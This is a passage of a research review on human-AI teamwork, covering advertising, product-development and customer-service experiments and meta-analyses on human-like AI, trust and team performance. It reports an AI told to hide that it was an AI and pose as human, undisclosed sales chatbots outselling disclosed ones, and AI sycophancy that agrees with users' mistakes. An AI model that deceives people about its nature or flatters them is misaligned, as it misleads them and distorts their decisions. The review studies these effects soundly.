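Field experiments come closer than games and laboratory tasks to the conditions of real work, which often has no clear score. People may also behave differently when the result matters to an employer or a customer. Some field experiments test a team's work on the public, and others study a real company's employees or customers. Researchers have mostly used them to test whether an AI helps at all, and have rarely compared a human-like AI with a machine-like one.

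### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, 2,234 people in the United States made online ads for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired 976 of them with each other and 1,258 with an AI running on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes in a shared workspace with a chat window, and participants could win prizes for the number and quality of their ads. The AI could chat, edit text, choose images and generate new ones, but only people could submit ads.

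The teams produced 11,024 ads, and about 1,200 other people rated them. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where they were shown to users 4.9 million times. The team members were strangers paid to work together online, so only the test of the finished ads was a field experiment.

People with an AI partner submitted 5.8 ads each, 50% more than the 3.9 submitted by each person with a human partner. A team of two people still submitted more ads (7.6) than one person with an AI (5.8).

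This does not show how much the AI contributed, because nobody worked alone. If discussing each ad with a human partner takes a lot of time, a person working alone might make as many ads as someone with an AI partner. The submission rule alone could also have slowed the human pairs down, because both members had to confirm each ad, while someone with an AI partner could submit one without anyone else's agreement.

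On seven-point scales, raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.33 points higher than the human pairs' text, but scored the human-AI teams' images 0.13 points lower. Raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind of ad. Ju and Aral think the AI was better at writing than at predicting which images people would like. The experiment took place in October 2024, so newer models may not have the same weakness. The human-AI teams' ads resembled one another more than the human pairs' ads did, which could be a drawback for a company that wants a variety of ideas.

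The two kinds of team did about equally well on X. Ads with better-rated text had a slightly higher click-through rate (the share of impressions that led to a click), and ads with better-rated images cost slightly less per click. Ju and Aral conclude that the human-AI teams' better text and worse images cancelled out. Their comparisons of clicks and costs hold these ratings constant, which removes the benefit of better text, but text rated 0.33 points higher would raise the click-through rate by only about 0.002 percentage points, from an average of roughly 0.15%.

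The ratings suggest that a well-calibrated person would have delegated more of the writing than of the image selection to this AI. We can't tell whether people did, because the experiment measured delegation only for text. The AI contributed about 58% of the text, while the average person in a human pair contributes 50% by definition. Ju and Aral counted sudden additions of more than ten characters as the AI's work, so the 58% may include some text that people pasted in themselves.

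Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say* (2025) gives earlier figures of 60% higher productivity and 23% fewer social messages from this experiment. In the February 2026 version, the figures are 50% and 18%. That version excludes 83 human-human sessions in which one partner did not finish, which may explain some of the change.

### Recognising the AI

Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI until the final survey. Ju and Aral also tried to make the AI pass as human. They instructed it, "Do not reveal you are an AI. Pretend you are a human", and encouraged it to write informally, with words like "nah" and "lol". Participants also waited a few seconds in a simulated queue before meeting it.

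The experiment therefore compared a person with an AI imitating a person. It did not test an openly labelled or machine-like AI, which might have done better or worse.

The AI's imitation of a human mostly failed. Ju and Aral report that 94.5% of people with an AI partner recognised it as one, while only 57.6% of people with a human partner recognised them as human. Participants rated their agreement with "I believe my partner was an AI during the task" from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted the midpoint, 4, as believing it. A participant who chose 4 because they had no idea would therefore have been counted as recognising an AI partner, but as failing to recognise a human one.

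Among people with an AI partner, those who recognised it as an AI worked with it differently from those who did not. The table compares the two groups by combining coefficients from Ju and Aral's regression.

| Behaviour with an AI partner | Difference if the person recognised the AI |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | About 15 more |
| Share of messages about the task | 5 percentage points higher |
| Share of social and emotional messages | 5 percentage points lower |
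| Share of text left to the AI | 4 percentage points higher |
| Direct edits to the text | About 200 more |

This fits Ju and Aral's argument that people do better when they drop their social habits with an AI and give it direct instructions. But they did not randomly assign who recognised the AI, and they asked about it only after the task. Someone who sent more messages had more chances to notice that the replies came from a machine. Ju and Aral also point out that people who are comfortable with AI may both recognise it more easily and use it more efficiently.

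The researchers interpret the extra edits as a sign that people checked their partner's work more closely once they recognised it as an AI. A simpler explanation is that people who were more involved in the task sent more messages, made more edits and learned more about their partner.

The comparison group is also small. If 94.5% of the 1,258 people recognised the AI, only about 70 did not. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment, reports that 85% of participants completed the final survey, yet the analysis of messages and recognition covers nearly everyone. If that analysis counted people who never answered the recognition question as not recognising the AI, some of the differences could have come from people who lost interest early. A better test would tell a random half of participants that their partner was an AI,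 as in the label experiments.

The experiment also provides only weak evidence that being sociable with an AI harms performance. The 18% drop in social and emotional messages is in their share of all messages. People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages in total, so they probably sent about a third more social and emotional ones.

Ju and Aral write that task-oriented communication improved productivity in human-AI teams, and give a coefficient of 4.69. But this is the difference between the results for the two kinds of team:

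- In human pairs, someone who sent only task-oriented messages would be expected to submit about 4.2 fewer ads than someone who sent none.
- With an AI partner, the same change goes with about 0.5 more ads.

The coefficient is therefore large mainly because more sociable human pairs made more ads. With an AI partner, the amount of task-oriented communication made little difference to productivity, but people who sent only task-oriented messages would be expected to write text rated about a third of a point higher. These results are also correlations, so they do not show that being less friendly to the AI would help a person write better ads.

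### Giving the AI a personality

The second paper covers only the 1,258 people with AI partners and their 7,266 ads. Ju and Aral had given each AI a prompt that randomly set each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to high or low, which produced 32 possible personalities. Participants had answered a ten-question test of the same traits before starting, so the researchers could test 25 pairings of a human trait with an AI trait.

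Three pairings had the largest effects on overall ad quality, all of them negative.

| Person | AI | Reported change in ad quality |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | 0.39 standard deviations worse |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | 0.29 standard deviations worse |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | 0.26 standard deviations worse |

Extraverted people wrote better ad text with an extraverted AI, while conscientious people and people high in openness both wrote better text with a conscientious AI. Ju and Aral conclude that neither matching personalities nor combining opposites works as a general rule.

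It would be easy to read the first row as saying that an extravert's ads became 0.39 standard deviations worse when the AI was conscientious. In Ju and Aral's model, however, a pairing effect compares people at the two ends of the scale. It measures how much more a conscientious AI lowers quality for the most extraverted person possible than for the least extraverted. Most people are much closer together than that. One standard deviation of extraversion was about 0.21 of the scale, so for one person a standard deviation above average and another a standard deviation below, the difference would be about

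0.42 × 0.39 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations

The AI's behaviour also varied very little. To check that the prompts worked, Ju and Aral measured features of the AI's messages, such as enthusiasm (for extraversion) and asking permission (for agreeableness). The high and low versions of each trait differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.15, a randomly chosen high-trait AI would score above a low-trait one only about 54% of the time. The prompts may have changed the AI in ways these features don't capture, but it is surprising that partners this similar had such different effects.

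Ju and Aral corrected for the number of pairings they tested, which makes chance findings less likely. But they analyzed ad quality using individual ratings, and each person made about six ads, each rated at least three times. Unless the analysis also accounted for correlation between ratings of the same person's ads, the results would look more certain than they are.

The pairings had weaker effects on how people felt about the teamwork. Participants answered 35 questions on subjects such as communication, mutual support and effort, and no pairing had a significant effect on their answers after correction. The largest estimated effects on social teamwork were about 0.20 standard deviations, and Ju and Aral say the sample was too small to tell whether effects of that size were real.

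Popular summaries give a more positive impression. MIT Sloan's *What is personality pairing?* reports that pairing conscientious people with a conscientious AI improved teamwork, but the latest paper does not support this. The summary also reports that extraverted people were more productive with a conscientious AI. Even if that is right, the same pairing harmed quality the most.

To understand the three worst pairings, Ju and Aral used a language model to label the chats. In each pairing, the AI questioned the person slightly less and took direction slightly more than an AI with a low level of the same trait. They suggest that a more compliant and sycophantic AI may have contributed to the worse ads. This would fit Ibrahim and colleagues' evidence that training a model to be warm can make it agree with users' mistakes. But a compliant AI should be a problem for everyone, so this does not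 explain why a conscientious AI was worse for extraverts in particular. Perhaps extraverts benefit more from a partner that challenges them.

People might choose the wrong AI for themselves. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 participants used AI assistants with different personality traits and opinions. They consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy. An assistant can earn that trust just by agreeing with the user, even when the user is wrong.

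The evidence that pairing affects advertising results is also indirect. Ju and Aral found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in text went with a 7.0% higher click-through rate, and multiplied this by 0.39 to estimate that the right pairing could raise the rate by about 2.7%. That calculation treats a difference in overall ad quality as a difference in text quality. It also uses the gap between the two ends of the extraversion scale, so a typical extravert should expect a smaller gain. MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), attributes a saving of 30 cents per click to better text, but the paper attributes it to better images.

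The experiment's main limitation for studying human-likeness is that all 32 versions of the AI had human-like personalities. An AI with low extraversion is like a reserved person rather than a machine. The experiment shows that the choice of personality may matter, but it did not test whether having a personality is better than having none.

Ju and Aral co-founded Pairium, a company that sells AI personalisation, so they have a financial interest in showing that it works. They declare this in the paper. They also registered the experiment in advance and published their data and code, which makes the results easier to check.

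### Product development at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied professionals at the household goods company Procter & Gamble as they worked on the company's own problems. The analysis covers 791 employees, who developed ideas for new products, packaging or marketing during a one-day online workshop. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with one person from research and one from the commercial side. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use a chatbot based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

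Unlike the advertising experiment, this one included people who worked alone without an AI. Experts rated the quality of each solution without knowing how it had been produced.

| Who worked on the solution | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher |

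One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The AI clearly helped individuals, but the evidence that it helped pairs is weaker because the difference between pairs with and without AI was not significant.

Everyone had to produce five ideas and choose one to develop, and people with AI chose less well. Pairs without AI picked the experts' top-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised ideas too readily, or that people understood ideas less well when an AI had helped produce them. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average, because the AI had raised the quality of all five.

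Employees with AI also reported a greater increase in positive emotions during the task. The abstract of *The Cybernetic Teammate* attributes this to the AI's "language-based interface". The experiment can't support that explanation, because everyone with AI used the same kind of interface. They may have felt better because the work was easier or because they were pleased with the result.

The experiment varied whether people had an AI and whether they had a human colleague, but not the AI's name, manner or label. "Teammate" in the title describes what the AI contributed, and we can't conclude that it would have contributed less if the company had presented it as a plain tool.

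### Calls from chatbots and angry customers

Companies have run larger field experiments on customer service. Customers do not share a task with a chatbot as teammates do, but these studies record behavior in real transactions, and some directly vary the chatbot's label or design.

The best-known result comes from Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, who randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. Both kept to a highly structured conversation. When the company did not disclose that the caller was a chatbot, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing it at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. By these figures, a disclosed chatbot would have sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker.

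Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as capable. The effect was smaller if the company disclosed the chatbot later in the call, or if the customer had used AI before. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, so disclosure may reduce sales less today.

This is strong evidence that a label can change behaviour, but fewer purchases are not necessarily worse decisions. Rejecting a correct diagnosis hurts the team's performance, whereas a customer who hangs up on a sales call may have lost nothing. The customers who bought from an undisclosed chatbot may also have regretted it.

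*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a field experiment at YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. The platform used a voice chatbot to call 11,000 drivers, who were randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced drivers' response rates by about 11%, while giving it human-like features, such as interjections, increased them.

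Of the field experiments described here, this is the closest to a direct test of human-like design, and it found a change in behaviour. Drivers may have reacted less strongly to disclosure than the customers in Luo and colleagues' experiment because a dispatcher offers them work rather than trying to sell them something. But a response rate measures willingness to deal with the chatbot, not whether drivers became better at deciding which jobs to take, which would be closer to calibration.

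Human-like design can also make a bad experience worse. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021), in *Blame the Bot*, analysed data from an international telecommunications company and ran four experiments. When customers were already angry, a more human-like chatbot left them less satisfied. Customers who were not angry slightly preferred the human-like version.

Crolic and colleagues explain this partly by customers' higher expectations of a human-like chatbot. Angry customers suffer most when it falls short because they most need a solution. Anger also makes people more likely to blame and punish others. This fits the argument that human-likeness can raise expectations of an AI, and goes against the idea that people forgive human-like machines more easily. An employee who turns to an AI teammate when a project is already going wrong may react as these customers did, but none of the five studies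 tested this.

### Evidence over months

The advertising teams worked together for 40 minutes and the Procter & Gamble employees for a day. There seem to be no long-term workplace experiments that compare a human-like AI teammate with a machine-like one.

The closest evidence to a field experiment on human-AI teams is a follow-up reported by Xu, Dai and Yan in *Online Appendix to "Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design"*. After the platform adopted the chatbot's human-like features, the researchers examined the phone records of 1,000 randomly selected drivers for changes in behaviour. This can show how people respond once a design is in everyday use. But other things may have changed at the same time, and a driver who answers calls from a chatbot dispatcher is not working with it on a shared task.

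Effects could grow or fade over a longer period. Employees may stop noticing an AI's friendly manner after a few weeks, or learn its weaknesses well enough that its manner no longer affects how much they rely on it. They may also check its work less as they get used to it. A company could test this by randomly giving some teams a human-like AI and others a plain version with the same accuracy, then recording for several months which of the AI's right and wrong answers each team accepted.

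## What the meta-analyses find

Many of the experiments described so far had too few participants to detect a small effect. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can also test for moderators, which are study features associated with larger or smaller effects.

Some meta-analyses compare AI partners with human ones. Others compare more human-like AI with less human-like AI, which is the choice designers have to make. Findings from one comparison do not settle the other. If people trust an AI less than a person, they may be reacting to the fact that it is an AI, which giving it a face would not change.

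### AI partners compared with human partners

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison of AI and human partners, pooling 468 results from 146 studies. In each study, people dealt with one partner, which they believed to be either an AI or a human. The two kinds of partner had the same role and performed equally well. Zhou and colleagues sorted the outcomes into 23 types and analysed each type separately.

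The meta-analyses report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A negative value here means a lower score with the AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
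| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Prosocial behaviour (such as sharing money) | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |

People thought the AI partners were less competent than human partners who performed equally well, but relied on both about equally. By the Bayes factors, the reliance results fit "no difference" about 13 times as well as "a difference", but the subjective trust results fit "no difference" only about 3 times as well. People may therefore still say they trust AI partners slightly less.

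The reliance figure measures what Zhou and colleagues call behavioural trust, which includes taking risks with a partner as well as relying on one. They count advice-taking under a separate category, social alignment, along with behaviour such as moving in time with a partner. The average difference in social alignment was also almost exactly zero.

An average near zero can result from opposite effects that roughly cancel out. In the label experiments, for example, people accepted more chess moves from a partner they knew was an AI, but were less willing to trust one in an economic game. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in the reliance results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. The figure was only 22% for prosocial behaviour, so people's lower generosity towards AI partners seems to depend less on the setting.

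However, the large gap in prosocial behaviour does not apply to every economic game. Zhou and colleagues categorise strategic choices separately, where players must anticipate what the other will do. This category presumably includes the prisoner's dilemma, and its average gap was only −0.09 and not significant.

The task performance result suggests that people do about as well with an AI teammate as with an equally capable human one. The review included only studies in which the AI and human teammates performed equally well, so the result does not show that AI teammates are as useful as human ones.

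### Does looking the same close the gap?

The gap in perceived competence was larger in the 15 studies where the AI and the human looked different (−0.61) than in the 8 where they looked the same (−0.17, not significantly different from zero). The gap in likeability also shrank, from −0.54 to −0.06, when they looked the same.

These studies do not isolate the effect of a human-like appearance, because an AI and a human partner can also look the same when neither has a face, as in a text chat. The results therefore do not show that giving an AI a human appearance would make it seem almost as competent as a person.

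The gap was also larger for physical robots (−0.67) than for virtual agents (−0.23), and face to face (−0.71) than through a computer (−0.28). These three findings may overlap, because a physical robot usually looks different from a person and people often meet one face to face. Zhou and colleagues had too few studies to test the moderators together.

The review also provides little evidence about current AI teammates. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the pooled studies used older programs or hidden human operators, and most involved a single meeting. The review covers only pairs, so it cannot show whether people respond to an AI differently in a larger team.

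In *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) pooled 95 articles with 82,751 participants and found that customers on average responded less favourably to AI agents. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (2026) summarises two other meta-analyses, one by Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025). Both found that customers reacted more negatively to automated agents than to people, but the difference was smaller than researchers had assumed.

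### More and less human-like AI

The most direct pooled test of human-like design is for text chatbots. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, combined 800 results from experiments that varied a chatbot's social cues, with 41,642 participants. People responded more favourably to the human-like versions (g = 0.36, 0.27 to 0.44). This average covers attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, and the benefit was larger for some of these than for others.

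An older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues covered 25 studies of human-like faces published between 1996 and 2005. According to Carter and colleagues, having a face explained about 2% of the variance in ratings such as liking and trust, and about 2% in behavioural measures such as task performance. More realistic faces improved ratings slightly further, explaining about 1% of the variance, but did not affect behaviour.

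Two per cent of the variance corresponds to a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations between two equal groups. Klein's estimate of 0.36 standard deviations corresponds to about 3% of the variance. The two results are therefore quite close, even though one concerns early on-screen faces and the other text chatbots.

In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust across 62 studies with 18,878 participants. They considered appearance, movement, personality and voice. (This is a different team from the one that compared AI and human partners.)

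Their moderator results are less encouraging for AI teammates. The overall correlation was weaker when the AI was a collaborator than when it was more like a servant, and weaker in organisational settings than elsewhere. It was also weaker for physical robots and for people who met the AI on site instead of remotely. Voice was an exception, as its association with trust was stronger in organisations than elsewhere. In the experiments by Westby and colleagues and by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, however, a more human voice had no detectable effect on trust or reliance.

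In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 results from studies of whether people would accept an AI in place of a human. On average, acceptance of the AI was 0.15 standard deviations lower than acceptance of a human. In their full statistical model, it was a further 0.38 standard deviations lower if the AI looked human or used human-like language.

This is weak evidence that human-likeness lowers acceptance. Only 18 of the 287 results involved a human-like AI. Before Li and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, human-likeness lowered acceptance by 0.15, which was not significant. The larger figure comes from a model with 22 variables, and adding variables can change an estimate a lot. For example, acceptance was about the same in studies that measured attitudes and studies that measured behaviour, but in the full model it was 0.27 lower for behaviour.

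Klein pooled experiments that changed how human-like a chatbot was, while Li and colleagues compared studies of human-like AI with studies of other AI. Those studies could have differed in many ways that their statistical model did not include. Klein's result is therefore better evidence about the effect of human-like cues, although it concerns favourable responses in general.

Li and colleagues advise companies to put capability ahead of a human-like interface. They report that an AI that people see as more capable than humans "increases acceptance by 13.15%". This means that a randomly chosen acceptance score for the more capable AI would be higher than one for the comparison about 63% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, not that 13% more people would use it.

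### Why the averages and recent experiments differ

Klein's average seems to conflict with some large recent experiments. For instance, the chatbot study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ruled out anything larger than a small effect on how much people entrusted to the chatbot. There are several ways to reconcile these results.

A friendly chatbot may easily improve rapport without changing whether people rely on it, and the average of the two effects will still be positive. In an experiment described by Carter and colleagues, which used six levels of facial realism, people preferred the more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to them. A meta-analysis by Mara, Appel and Gnambs covers how much people like robots, not whether they trust them. In 49 studies, people responded more positively as robots went from low to medium human-likeness. Moving robots seemed more human than static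 ones but were not necessarily more likeable.

As with the simulated financial adviser, a correlation between human-likeness and trust may have causes other than design, such as a general liking for chatbots. Pooling more studies makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but does not rule out these other causes.

Imagined scenarios can exaggerate differences in how people rate their partners. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, people who only imagined an interaction rated AI partners 0.71 standard deviations below human ones on qualities such as empathy and rapport. People who took part in an interaction rated AI partners 0.08 standard deviations higher, which was not a significant difference. These studies compared AI with humans, but asking people to judge a description of a warm or cold chatbot could exaggerate differences too. Of the 287 results that Li and colleagues pooled,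 280 came from hypothetical scenarios.

Publication bias could inflate the averages too. Klein's datasets averaged about 209 people. In a study that size with two equal groups, a difference must be at least about 0.27 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.10 and journals publish mainly significant results, the published studies will greatly overstate it. Klein also searched for unpublished research, which should have reduced this bias. Li and colleagues included only journals and conferences in the top half of their fields, though their tests found little sign of bias.

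Finally, some participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. Yee and colleagues worried that this could explain much of the small effect of faces. Such guessing should affect ratings of a friendly face more than decisions with money at stake, which would help explain why human-like cues often improve only ratings.

### When a team beats both of its members

A team can rely heavily on an AI and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It uses "synergy" for what other researchers call complementarity, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone.

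Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their earlier review in a paper in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. Almost none of the paper's studies were in the earlier review, but they show the same pattern.

| Team compared with | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

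People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but the average team did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In the 2024 review, teams outperformed their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when that member was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, in which people worked on several tasks with an AI.

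| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For hotel reviews, people could have scored about 69% by following the AI on a random 78% of cases and their own judgement on the rest. They would have done better by always following the AI. For birds, no random mixture of the two could have scored above 81%. People scored higher than that, so they must have chosen well between their own answers and the AI's, either by spotting its mistakes or by knowing when they were unsure themselves.

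A human-like cue that made people accept more advice of every kind would therefore probably have raised the score for hotel reviews but could have lowered it for birds.

The type of task also mattered in the 2024 review. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than their better member when deciding between fixed options, but 0.19 better when creating content. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. The review has much less evidence on creative work, as about 85% of its results came from decisions and 10% from creation, according to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024).

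The 2026 update has 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, can be used to test whether a team outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. The other studies did not measure the AI's performance alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded eight outlying experiments, the shortfall fell from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained significant. The estimate of how much AI helps people may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits.

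AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, using a model from another company, agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers. It found no errors in the numbers extracted from the 30 papers whose data it checked. The results are reassuring, but the checks were small.

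In the update, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Their gain over the person working alone was also larger when the AI explained its answers. Neither feature had a significant effect in the 2024 review, which included only three experiments with a planned division of labour. Both reviews tested these features by comparing different studies, so the features may not have caused the improvements.

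The average is negative, but not every team falls short. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have been copying its answers.

Neither of the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues reports whether human-like AI made teams more or less successful. The update excluded Wizard of Oz studies and papers that measured only people's experience of the AI, so it left out much of the research on human-likeness.

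### No pooled estimate of calibration

None of these meta-analyses estimates whether human-like cues help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and this can't be inferred from the pooled figures for reliance. Suppose an AI is right half the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. If a cue makes the person accept 10 percentage points more of the right advice and 10 points less of the wrong advice, overall reliance stays the same, but the team's accuracy rises by 5 points under the formula used earlier.

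The closest pooled evidence concerns feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Few of the studies gave people much chance to learn how good the AI was, for example by showing them the correct answers. Teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave such feedback, though the paper calls this result tentative.

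Feedback also seemed to change the effect of explanations. Studies with both explanations and feedback tended to find that teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, while studies with explanations but no feedback tended to find the opposite. People may need to see outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe. This fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which participants could tell good assistants from bad ones only when they saw the correct answers. But the re-analysis measured team results, not how often people accepted right and wrong advice, and the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

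A meta-analysis of calibration would need to know how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice, both from a human-like AI and from a plainer one with the same accuracy. Few experiments report these rates. Tsuchiya and Baba do, and Carter and colleagues give d-prime. Even in Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance, most studies left out under-reliance. Researchers who have records of each decision could calculate the missing rates without running new experiments.
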